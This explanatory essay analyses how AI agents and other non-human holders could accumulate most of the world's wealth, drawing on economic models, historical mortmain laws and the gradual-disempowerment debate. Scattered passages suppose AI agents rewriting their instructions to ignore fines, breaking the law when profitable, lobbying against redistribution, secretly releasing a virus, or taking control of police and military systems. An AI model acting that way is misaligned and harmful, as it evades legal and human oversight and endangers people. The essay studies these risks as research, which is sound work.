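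None of this deters an agent that doesn't mind losing money. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked, in response to Milei's proposal, what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied, according to Pearson, that an agent might value its own survival or resources. He has a point, since every agent has to get computing power from somewhere. But an agent that can edit its own instructions might rewrite them to ignore fines. Another might break the law whenever it could pay the fine and still profit.

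Pearson expects capital requirements to work best on agents that already obey the law most of the time, much as speeding tickets work on ordinary drivers. The requirements might also restrain an agent in situations its training didn't cover. But a determined criminal would not register, and money can't undo some harms, such as an agent publishing a patient's psychiatric records.

Capital requirements would also mean that agents had to own assets. If a million agents each had to hold $556,000 of their own, they would hold $556 billion in total. Pearson worries that the agents that care most about money and have the fewest competing goals would end up with the most of it.

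## How the wealth share of non-human holders could grow

The $556 billion that a million agents might have to hold is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's wealth. *Non-human holders* are entities with wealth that no living person can claim or redirect to other purposes, such as an AI with property rights or an ownerless company run by an AI. A holder's *wealth share* is its wealth divided by all the wealth in the economy. For that share to become large, the holder's wealth has to grow faster than everyone else's for a long time.

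### How long it would take to own half

McKinsey's *Household wealth watch* (2026) estimates that the world's total wealth was $600 trillion in 2025 and that households owned 95 percent of it. The figures in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion of personal wealth in 56 markets. UBS estimates that they hold over 92 percent of the world's wealth, so the two estimates roughly agree.

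The ratio of a holder's wealth to everyone else's grows at the difference between their growth rates. If this gap stays constant and growth compounds continuously,

years to own half = ln(everyone else's wealth ÷ holder's wealth) ÷ gap

where ln is the natural logarithm and a gap of 5 percentage points counts as 0.05.

| Holder's starting wealth | 5-point gap | 20-point gap | 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
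| $100,000 | 450 years | 113 years | 45 years |
| $1 billion | 266 years | 67 years | 27 years |
| $1 trillion | 128 years | 32 years | 13 years |

The gap matters much more than the starting sum. An agent that starts with $100,000 and keeps a 20-point gap reaches half of the world's wealth long before a holder that starts with $1 billion and keeps a 5-point gap. The $1 billion holder would look unimportant for most of that time, because it needs 174 years to reach 1 percent and another 92 to reach half.

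Household wealth has grown by an average of 5.9 percent a year since 2000, and by 7.3 percent in 2025, according to Lichtenberg's *McKinsey* (2026). To beat the average since 2000 by 5 points, a holder's wealth would have to grow by about 11 percent a year after all costs. UBS reports that wealth rose by 10.8 percent in 2025, but notes that a weaker dollar made wealth outside the United States look larger.

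Much of this growth came from higher prices for existing assets. McKinsey attributes only 20 percent of the 2025 increase to real capital formation, such as new buildings and machines. A holder that owned a small slice of every asset would have gained from rising prices at the same rate as everyone else, so its share of total wealth would not have changed.

### Why fortunes usually lose their share

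In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano started from a deliberately simple model in which whoever controls resources now also controls what they produce. Shares of wealth would never change if everyone invested everything, but if some people spent part of their wealth, the most patient investors would slowly end up with nearly all the wealth. In this model, a windfall of 1 percent of the world's wealth could remain 1 percent for a very long time.

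Real fortunes don't behave like this. Christiano thinks this is mainly because the most important resource is people, whom nobody can own or pass on. Most income is wages. If capital gets 30 percent of all income, a holder with 1 percent of the capital gets only 0.3 percent of the income. If everyone saves the same fraction of their income, the holder contributes only 0.3 percent of new savings, so its share of wealth falls. When total wealth grows at 5 percent a year, that share halves about every 20 years.

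The holder can make up for this by saving more. If everyone else saves 20 percent of their income, it has to save 67 percent to keep its share of wealth. Few families do that for generations, but an AI with low running costs might. If it saved everything, its share would grow even in an economy where people did most of the work. But its wealth would grow only about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than total wealth, so a holder starting with $1 billion would need more than 500 years to own half of all wealth.

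Governments also tax large fortunes and redistribute some of the money. When owners die, their wealth passes to heirs or managers who want somewhat different things, so after a few generations it may serve purposes very different from the founder's.

Christiano argues that each of these obstacles could weaken if machines did the work. Someone with 1 percent of the machines would get 1 percent of the income from work as well as 1 percent of all other income. An owner could design a machine to share its goals and manage its wealth, and copies of that machine could go on doing so indefinitely. Taxes might also become less of an obstacle, because machines could persuade people to give them political representation and then vote against redistribution.

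The claim about politics looks weakest. No government seems close to giving AI systems a vote, and several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. Voters might also become more eager to tax large fortunes once they no longer earned wages.

The argument about managers depends on people learning how to give a machine exactly the goals they want. If they can't, wealth could still end up being used for goals that nobody chose, but those goals might not stay the same for long. Christiano called his conclusion plausible but far from certain. The argument also explains only how a holder could keep its share, not why one that starts with almost nothing would grow faster than others and so gain share.

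### Accurate and patient investors

Better judgement is one reason their wealth share could grow. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that, in an economy where people can trade every risk, only a trader's patience and beliefs determine whether it survives or its share of consumption shrinks to nothing. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, markets favour those who predict accurately.

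The betting market from earlier shows how fast this can happen. An agent with 1 percent of the wealth thinks an event has a 90 percent chance, everyone else thinks 50 percent, and the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose the agent is right and the same kind of bet comes up repeatedly. If everyone follows the Kelly rule, each bet multiplies the ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's by

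agent's probability for what happened ÷ others' probability for what happened

That is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, when the event happens, and 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, when it doesn't. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368

per bet. To go from 1 percent to half, the agent needs the ratio to grow 99-fold. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, this takes 12 or 13 bets on average.

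The result requires everyone to use all their wealth for these bets and the others never to learn. After a dozen bets, the event would have happened about eleven times, so the others would have to ignore strong evidence to keep believing it had a 50 percent chance. An agent that is only slightly better informed than its competitors gains on them very slowly. If the others had put the chance at 85 percent from the start, the agent would have needed about 420 bets.

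Some people also learn from prices. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the market-selection models to traders whose beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. In the betting example, the price moves towards 90 percent as the agent gets richer, so traders who learn from it would become harder to beat.

An agent with more accurate beliefs can still lose wealth share if it spends more than the others. Suppose the others put the probability of an outcome at 85 percent and spend 1 percent of their wealth between bets, while the agent puts it at the correct 90 percent but spends 5 percent. On average, the agent's more accurate belief adds about 0.011 per bet to the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to theirs, but its higher spending subtracts 0.041, so its share falls.

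Blume and Easley later showed that meeting the known conditions for survival doesn't guarantee it. Their original paper also found that wealth may not shift to accurate traders when some risks can't be traded, and most events in a real economy can't be bet on in any market. A trader who is wrongly optimistic about future returns may then save more than a realistic one and become richer. An AI that forecasts well would gain only where someone would take the other side of its bets.

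### Capital's share of income

A holder that owns capital but earns no wages would find it easier to keep its share of wealth if more of the economy's income went to capital. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could eventually push capital's share of income close to 100 percent, up from a historical 20 to 40 percent in rich countries.

Capital's share of income depends on how fast returns fall as capital accumulates. Suppose $100 of capital earns 10 percent, or $10. If capital doubles and the return falls to 4 percent, capital earns only $8 and its share of income is likely to fall. If the return falls only to 7 percent, capital earns $14 and its share could rise. Until now, more machines have needed more workers to run them, so returns have fallen quickly and wages have risen. Machines that could do any job would remain useful however many there were, so returns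 would fall more slowly.

In such an economy, according to Trammell and Patel, small differences in saving and returns would compound without limit. The winners would be those who started richest, saved the most, took risks roughly according to the Kelly rule and could commit to keeping this up. Trammell and Patel focus mainly on rich families and their trusts. An AI with few needs and no heirs might save and commit more reliably than a family, but it would probably not start among the richest.

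The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share would get close to 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he points out that people stop adding capital when its return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting. Fast progress raises depreciation because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the hardware has to return at least 33 percent. For capital to grow without limit, its return would have to stay high enough indefinitely, no matter how much capital had accumulated. Capital's share could instead level off at 70 or 80 percent.

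Albrecht may well be right about the limit, but a non-human holder doesn't need capital's share of income to reach 100 percent. When that share was 30 percent, the holder had to save 67 percent of its income to keep up with people who saved 20 percent of theirs. At 70 percent, it would have to save only 29 percent, so people's wages would no longer be much of an obstacle.

A higher share for capital helps everyone who owns capital, though, and people own nearly all of it. If returns rise from 6 to 60 percent for all investors, a non-human holder's wealth still grows no faster than that of a human who saves just as much. The change instead widens the gap between people who own capital and people who live on wages.

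### Machines that copy themselves

Machines that can make other machines can also grow in number. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software allocates a fixed amount of output to new machines, which run the same software, and the rest to consumer goods. People are best off when each machine makes exactly one replacement.

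Suppose a software error causes a few machines to make an average of 1.01 copies each per round, while the rest make one. If nothing limits them, a type that began as one machine in a million would make up half of all machines after about 1,400 rounds. The arithmetic is the same as for wealth, with a growth gap of about 1 percent per round.

Prices could limit the spread of machines with faulty software. If buyers could tell exactly what software a machine ran, they would pay less for the faulty machines, which make fewer goods for people. Firms would then use fewer of them until none were left. In practice, buyers can only judge a machine by imperfect signs of how it performs, and small faults are hard to spot.

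Ely and Szentes show that as the fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage. For example, a fault a tenth as large might have a tenth of the advantage but only a hundredth of the penalty. Unless the tests are perfect, some fault is small enough to spread, and further small faults can then spread in the same way. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

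Throughout the model, people own the firms and the electricity, and the machines own nothing. Non-human holders' legal share of wealth therefore stays at zero, even when all output goes to a purpose no person chose. Someone tracking only what AI systems own would not detect that this was happening.

Real owners might react before then. *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI with the domestication of animals, where people choose which traits to breed. Developers and buyers can plan ahead and prefer obedient systems, so even fierce competition between AI systems need not favour selfish ones. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers look at one machine at a time and no firm has a reason to act for the whole economy. But a government could notice the falling supply of consumer goods without inspecting individual machines, and order changes to all of them. *The Selfish Machine* still agrees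 that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Similar selection could affect agents that hold money. Suppose two agents each earn a profit of $1,000 a month, and a new copy costs $1,000 to set up. An agent that pays its developer 80 percent can afford a copy every five months, while an agent that keeps everything can afford a copy every month. Agents that keep everything would soon outnumber those that pay their developers, even if no agent wanted to be rich. Competition between the copies, or higher rents for chips, would eventually slow this growth.

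### Keeping a gap for decades

High returns are much easier to earn on a small sum than on a large one. The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which returned about 39 percent a year after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). At that rate, a $10 billion fund that reinvested everything would exceed the world's present wealth in about 33 years. Medallion instead paid out its profits and stayed at around $10 billion, because its trades would not work with much more money.

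The size of the economy also limits how fast a holder's share can grow. McKinsey puts household wealth at 4.8 times world GDP, so GDP is about $119 trillion. A holder with a tenth of today's wealth would have $60 trillion. To keep growing 50 percentage points faster than average, it would have to gain about $34 trillion in a year. If capital gets 30 percent of GDP, that is almost all the income that capital earns worldwide. The holder could therefore reach half in 27 years, as in that column of the table, only if the economy grew much faster than today's or the holder took a great deal from other people.

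Growing 20 percentage points faster than the average rate is less extreme, and billionaires as a group recently came close to it for a year. UBS reports that their wealth rose by close to 25 percent, but the number of billionaires also grew by about 13 percent, so part of the increase came from new billionaires. Lists of the rich always overrepresent people who have just had a good year, so these figures are weak evidence about whether one owner could sustain such growth for 67 years.

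An AI's advantage in judgement may not last either, since rivals can use the same models. Trammell and Patel expect that investors with the same budget will eventually get equally good advice. They think large investors might keep an advantage because the most promising companies tend to be private. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. An agent with $100,000 could not normally invest in private companies.

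Running costs also slow the growth of small holdings more than large ones. Continuous computing at $1 an hour reduces the annual growth of $100,000 by 8.8 percentage points but makes no noticeable difference to $1 billion. An agent that runs for an hour a day could avoid most of this cost, but it would have less time to find good investments.

### Surviving and holding title

The calculation also assumes that the holder lasts long enough. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything through theft, a shutdown, a lawsuit or confiscation. Starting with $1 billion, it has a 77 percent chance of surviving the 27 years it needs at a 50-point gap. The chance falls to 51 percent at a 20-point gap and 7 percent at a 5-point gap. A holder could lower the risk by spreading its wealth among many companies and countries, but a change in the law could affect all of them at once.

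Without legal title, a holder couldn't own most of the world's wealth, because so much of it is land, buildings and company shares. The holder could still build up cryptocurrency, but it would eventually have to buy these other assets through a company or through a person who could claim them.

People would presumably own the machines as well, at least at first. When an owner's AI finds a good investment, the owner gets the profit, and the wealth share of non-human holders doesn't change. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AIs will nevertheless come to own the capital, because fast progress keeps creating new kinds of capital and AIs will know about them first. Knowing first would help an AI that was already allowed to invest for itself, but it doesn't explain how an AI that works for somebody else would come to keep the profits.

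Owners could give their wealth to AI agents. Someone with no heirs, for example, might leave a fortune to an AI with instructions to pursue some cause forever. Such gifts could matter more than anything an agent earned. If an agent started with $100,000 and its wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than total wealth, it would take about 184 years to increase its share as much as a $1 billion bequest would.

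### Taxes and spending rules

Moderate taxes could stop a holder with a small advantage. If a holder's wealth grows at 10.9 percent a year and everyone else's grows at 5.9 percent, the gap is 5 points, and a holder starting with $1 billion would need 266 years to own half of all wealth. A 25 percent tax on the holder's gains would cut its growth to 8.2 percent and the gap to about 2.3 points, which would lengthen the time to about 585 years. A 46 percent tax would close the gap. If the gap were 50 points, a 25 percent tax would only lengthen the time from 27 years to 37.

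A spending rule can work in the same way. US law generally requires private foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A similar rule for a non-human holder would cancel a 5-point gap if the money went to other people and not to the holder's own companies. Trammell and Patel think the 5 percent minimum would be almost meaningless in a fully automated economy because returns could be many times higher. They suggest that governments could also set a minimum spending rate for individuals.

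Taxes on capital could become harder to collect as returns rise. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, it takes around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the first at a return of 5 percent a year, and one year at a return of 100 percent. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on a tax, but each would gain by attracting the capital that the others taxed.

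Even a tax that every country adopted might hurt workers. Albrecht argues that savers who earn less after tax will save less, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. A tax on only non-human holders would probably do less harm while those holders were small, because untaxed savers could provide the capital instead. It would do more harm if non-human holders already owned most of the capital.

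### Earlier laws against undying owners

Legislatures have dealt before with owners that never die. In medieval England, when a tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir who took over the land, or got the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income permanently. People called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand". The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 forbade giving land to religious bodies without permission, on pain of forfeiture.

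The Crown sold licences that allowed exceptions. Religious houses also got around the law by having a friendly landowner hold land in his own name for their benefit, much as three friends could own a company and let an AI run it. Parliament closed that loophole in 1391 and extended the rules to towns and guilds. The statute limited what monasteries could acquire, but they still owned a great deal of land until Henry VIII began to dissolve them and confiscate it in the 1530s.

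Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried to make money grow without an owner who could spend it. He left most of his fortune, including over £600,000 besides his land, in a trust that would reinvest all its income. Certain descendants would get the money only when the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons who were alive at his death had died. His family challenged the will in court, but the judges upheld it, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805.

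Estimates of how large the fund might become alarmed Parliament, which passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 to limit how long a trust could reinvest its income, in many cases to 21 years after the founder's death. The act did not apply to Thellusson's will, so his trust continued until 1856. According to the *Encyclopædia Britannica* of 1911, people had expected over £14 million, but heavy expenses left the heirs with not much more than Thellusson had bequeathed. At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million.

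The two cases suggest that legislatures can act against owners that never die while those owners' holdings are still fairly small, even based on forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Those owners were easier targets than an AI would be, since land can't move abroad and English courts supervised Thellusson's trustees. Both cases also involved people who wanted the money back, lords in one and disinherited relatives in the other. An AI that had earned its wealth by trading might have no such opponents.

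England has since relaxed both sets of rules. Parliament abolished the mortmain laws in 1960, and in 2009 it removed the limits on reinvestment for most new private trusts, which can now last 125 years. Several US states let trusts last forever. A private trust normally needs beneficiaries who can enforce it, so somebody can still claim the money. But some places, including the Cayman Islands, allow a trust to serve a purpose instead, as long as someone is appointed to enforce it. An AI could manage such a trust's investments for as long as the trustee let it.

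## What changes when non-human holders own most of the wealth

Suppose non-human holders own 90 percent of an economy's wealth, however they came by it. It may seem that money no longer limits what they can do. But "removing the limit" could mean at least three things:

- *Setting prices*: a holder's own decisions move market prices, so it no longer has to take them as given.
- *Independence*: it no longer needs people as customers or workers.
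- *Security*: nobody can take its wealth away.

Owning most of the wealth can let a holder set prices without making it independent of people or safe from confiscation. A medieval monastery might own most of the land in a district and set the rents there, but it needed tenants to pay them, and Henry VIII could confiscate the land.

The purchase claim holds despite all three. A holder can't spend more than it controls or buy what doesn't exist, however rich it is. Great wealth can even leave a holder with less to buy. At current prices, a holder with 10 percent of all assets can exchange them for another 10 percent, and a holder with half can exchange them for the other half, but a holder with 90 percent can buy at most the 10 percent that others own.

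### Bidding for energy

At the trading post described earlier, the price is the total money bid divided by the quantity for sale. Suppose people bid $100,000 for 1,000 units of energy.

| Holders' bid | Price per unit | Units for people | Units for holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $101 | about 990 | about 10 |
| $900,000 | $1,000 | 100 | 900 |

People spend the same amount in both cases but get about a tenth as much energy in the second. The share claim still holds exactly, so nothing changes abruptly when the holders' share of the money passes one half. In a company, by contrast, an owner with 51 percent of the votes can overrule everyone else.

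It also matters who receives the money. If people own the energy and sell all of it, they collect $1 million, $900,000 of it from the holders. They end up with 100 units of energy and ten times the money they started with. The holders have 900 units and no money, so they must sell people something, such as medicines, before they can buy next year's energy. Owners can also keep any unit of energy they value at more than $1,000.

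If the holders own the energy, they get their own $900,000 back plus the $100,000 that people bid. People still get 100 units, but they have no money left for next year unless the holders want something that people can sell.

The holders' wealth therefore helps people who own what the holders want and hurts people who have to buy it, and these are often different people. A tenant with $1,000 to spend on energy could buy about ten units at the lower price but only one at the higher price, even if his landlord has become rich by selling energy.

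### One holder or a million

A single holder with $900,000 can gain by spending less. If it halves its bid to $450,000, the price falls to $550 and the holder gets 818 units, which is 91 percent of the energy it bought before, for half the money. This is market power on the buyer's side. Other buyers also benefit, since their $100,000 now buys 182 units instead of 100, but the energy sellers receive $450,000 less.

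If the $900,000 is instead divided among a million competing agents, each has 90 cents. An agent that halves its bid gets half as much energy, and the price stays at about $1,000. Non-human holders still own most of the wealth, but each takes prices as given, like the small traders in Aumann's model.

The agents could have the single holder's market power only if they acted together, and each has a reason not to. If they all agree to halve their bids, the price falls to $550. An agent that secretly goes back to bidding 90 cents gets twice as much energy as the others and pays $550 for units it was willing to buy at $1,000. Simulated pricing agents learned to cooperate despite a similar incentive, but there were only a few of them, and each could see the others' prices.

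Shared goals would solve the problem more easily. If the agents don't care which of them gets the energy, none of them gains by breaking the agreement. Running on the same model doesn't guarantee shared goals, because two copies that each try to increase their own balance are competitors.

### An economy without people

The economist Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, rejects as a fallacy the idea that AI holders would always need human customers to buy what their machines produce. In his framework, humans and machines both absorb resources, supply work, and grow in number if they absorb enough. Humans need food and machines need electricity, but he told the Darden School of Business that the basic economic function is the same.

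Each kind of entity has a subsistence level, the amount per head that keeps its number constant. Production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. In Korinek's simplest example,

output = land^α × (human work + machine work)^(1 − α)

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the land. If α is one half, output is the square root of land times total work. Suppose there are 100 units of land. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live, while a machine does the same work but needs only a quarter of a unit. With these invented numbers, the populations settle as follows:

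| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Pay for a unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, and there are no machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| People own all of it | 133 | 267 | 200 | 0.25 |
| People own a tenth of it | 22 | 1,443 | 383 | 0.131 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.125 |

In the machine-only economy, 1,600 machines produce 400 units and use all of them for power, repairs and replacements. The machines buy from each other, so there is no shortage of customers.

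When people own all the land, competition from machines halves their pay, to a quarter of what they need to live. But rent from the land makes up the difference, and the economy can support more people than before. If the population stayed at 100, each person would have 1.25 units, or 25 percent more than without machines. Korinek notes that one could call these machines "emancipated but broke". They may be legally free, but they earn only their running costs and can't save to buy land.

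How people fare in this model thus depends mainly on who owns the land. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, gives the example of farm horses, which worked alongside people for centuries until tractors replaced them. The horses had no land to rent out when their work lost its value.

If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek's model predicts that the human population will shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

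- People keep all the income from land and other fixed resources, which in his terms means that AI systems have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for the resources that people live on. Machines that ran on sunlight in orbit, for example, would not bid for farmland.
- Machines need some good that only people can help make.

If non-human holders own most of the wealth, the first condition has probably failed already, and people have to rely on the other two.

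The model is harsher than reality in assuming that the population grows until people have only just enough to live on. In rich countries, birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. The model also assumes that machines can do every kind of work, but in a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. A holder that owned most of today's wealth would still need people to build its data centres and repair its power lines, so it could set prices long before it could do without human workers.

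Korinek also tried to measure how much economic output machines already absorb. In the US accounts for 2018, household consumption was 68 percent of GDP and investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, was 18 percent. He thinks 18 percent is far too low, because companies record most of their AI spending as a running cost rather than as investment. But investment also includes factories that make shoes for people, so neither figure measures how much of the economy served purposes that no person had chosen.

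### Keeping resources for people

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists three policies for a world in which people and machines compete for fixed resources. The trading post shows roughly how each might work when non-human holders have $900,000 and people have $100,000.

- *Subsistence income.* If the government takes $200,000 from the holders and gives it to people, people can bid $300,000 and get 300 units. The payment has to rise with the price of energy, since $100,000 buys 990 units when the holders are poor and only 100 when they are rich.
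- *Reservation.* The government could instead set aside 300 units that only people may buy. They would pay $333 a unit, while the holders would bid the price of the other 700 units up to $1,286. Anyone who resold a reserved unit to a holder could make about $950, so the reservation would last only if the government banned resale or people chose not to sell. Korinek accordingly describes these as restricted property rights.
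- *Steering progress.* Governments could encourage some technologies over others. Making machines more efficient isn't necessarily the answer. If each machine in the land example needed half as much, the machine-only economy would have 6,400 machines instead of 1,600, and a person's work would be worth half as much. Machines that used different resources from people would do more good.

Governments would also need a new source of revenue. In his lecture, Korinek says that they now raise most of their money from taxes on labour. He expects them to switch first to taxing consumption and eventually to taxing the accumulation of AI capital.

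### Why states might stop serving people

All three policies need a government willing to act against the owners of most of the wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments could lose their reasons to do so. States have served their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and interpret and enforce the laws. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing revenue or facing a revolt, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems earned the taxable profits and did the policing, these restraints would weaken. The paper compares this to *rentier states*, which live on oil money or similar income and so depend less on their citizens.

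The argument about companies is similar. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most of that money comes from work. In the US, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. If wages disappeared and non-human holders did most of the spending, companies would increasingly produce for those holders.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well, perhaps better than today, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as the holders with $900,000 did at the trading post.

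Kulveit and colleagues argue that the natural remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing the money, only shifts the burden onto the state. Suppose every household lives on a government payment of $40,000 a year, funded by AI profits. If the government cuts the payment to $20,000, its revenue doesn't fall. The households can't strike because they have no jobs, so voting is almost the only power they have left.

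All of this could happen even if AI systems owned nothing at first. The British tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. Similarly, people might own shares in companies that AI systems run but have no real influence over those companies. If the shareholders could no longer take their money back, the AI systems would in effect own it.

### What would make the holders secure?

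As with citizens, a government has reason to protect the holders only while it needs them. Suppose the holders' companies make $2 trillion a year in profit and pay 40 percent of it in tax. If the government could seize the companies and run them equally well, it would collect $2 trillion a year instead of $800 billion. If the companies stopped working without the holders, seizing them would cost the government the $800 billion. The holders are therefore safe if they are hard to replace, while wealth alone makes them a more tempting target.

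A holder would be much safer from having its wealth seized if its AI systems ran the police, the army or anything else the government would use against it. Gaining that kind of control doesn't necessarily take much wealth. A company that supplied the software for a country's drones might be harder to dispossess than one that owned a tenth of the country's land.

The number of holders also matters. A million competing holders would need protection from each other as well as from the government, so each would have a reason to support courts and property law. A single dominant holder would need courts and property law less.

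### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies use their wealth to gain political influence, then use that influence to gain more wealth. Jedlička points out that people who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics can organise, and that fear of a change can provoke a reaction before it arrives. The American state laws against AI personhood are a modest example of this resistance.

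Jedlička still expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could alone cause serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice or coordinate, because companies that profit from AI can influence both governments and public opinion. Resistance would probably work best early, while governments still depended on human taxpayers and soldiers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises what seems the more serious difficulty, which is that it is hard to see how all people could lose control if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. An owner could ask an AI to invest her money, warn her about threats to it, and give it back. The essay accepts that everyone might still lose power in such a world, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

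That figure is one writer's guess, but the argument behind it is a good reason to doubt that non-human holders would come to own most of the wealth while AI systems remained obedient. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if they did own most of it, since asking for the money back would no longer help.

### Richer with a smaller share

Matthew Barnett agrees with much of the pessimism about wages in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), where he considers AI that can do any job. Adding AI workers and machines makes land and energy relatively scarcer, so each additional worker adds less output. Suppose output depends on labour, capital and land with exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a millionfold while land stays fixed, output grows about 250,000-fold, and wages fall to about a quarter of their former level. Technology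 would have to become about four times as productive to keep wages from falling.

Barnett thinks technology may improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* is more optimistic, because in the simplest models people keep a comparative advantage in some work and wages rise. Barnett has answered similar arguments by saying that this work could still pay too little to buy food, as in the earlier bookkeeping example.

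He also stresses that people with low wages needn't be poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect people to live on investments, rent and government payments. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

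People could become richer even while their share of the economy fell:

change in people's income = growth of the economy × change in their share

If the economy grows tenfold and people's share falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, their income doubles, but it halves if their share falls to 5 percent. Growth doesn't add to resources in fixed supply, though. At the trading post, people with 20 percent of the money would get 200 of the 1,000 units of energy, however many other goods the economy produced. To live as well on 200 units as they used to on 990, they would have to use energy about five times as efficiently.

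For people to benefit, AI systems would also have to respect people's property. Much like Salib and Goldstein, Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that most AI systems would do so if they could own things and trade. Even an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by running a factory than by stealing and risking a shutdown.

A critic replying to the essay accepts that such an AI would gain from owning property, but thinks it would also look for profitable crimes. The critic's example is an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett answers that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because laws and institutions make cooperation worthwhile. The critic thinks the main reason people rarely plot against each other is that they want to fit in, which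 an AI might not.

Barnett's case seems stronger for a million competing holders than for one. If the holders agreed to rob people because people were weak, the weakest holders might reasonably fear that they would be next. A single dominant holder would have no such fear, and perhaps nobody would be strong enough to shut it down.

### Where the two sides disagree

Kulveit and Barnett both think wages could collapse, but they disagree about whether governments would keep providing for people they no longer needed. Barnett and his co-authors point out that developed countries have raised social spending from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, much of it for people who don't work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still needed the rest of the population. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a "thin veneer" view in which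 governments and owners of capital would have no incentive to offer more than bare subsistence once they could do without workers. The historical trend doesn't show who is right, because countries grew richer and came to need educated citizens at the same time.

Oil states are a better test, and both sides use them. Barnett and his co-authors cite Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens get minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. This supports their view that a government can be generous to people whose work it hardly needs. But Qatar's citizens can't vote their ruler out, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about power. The migrants are a problem for both sides, because the country depends on their work but gives most of its welfare benefits only to citizens, so being useful doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth.

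The comparison with Qatar also holds only if people own the AI workforce, or can at least tax it, as Qatar's state controls the oil. If non-human holders owned 90 percent of the wealth, most of the money for those $150,000 payments would have to come from them. Barnett's optimism about living standards would then depend on the holders accepting high taxes, or on people having kept the land and energy the holders want to buy.

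The last disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends, even if everyone lived as well as they do today. Barnett thinks it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of AI systems with equally sophisticated minds. On his view, it might not be a loss if such systems owned most of the wealth and people lived comfortably on the rest.
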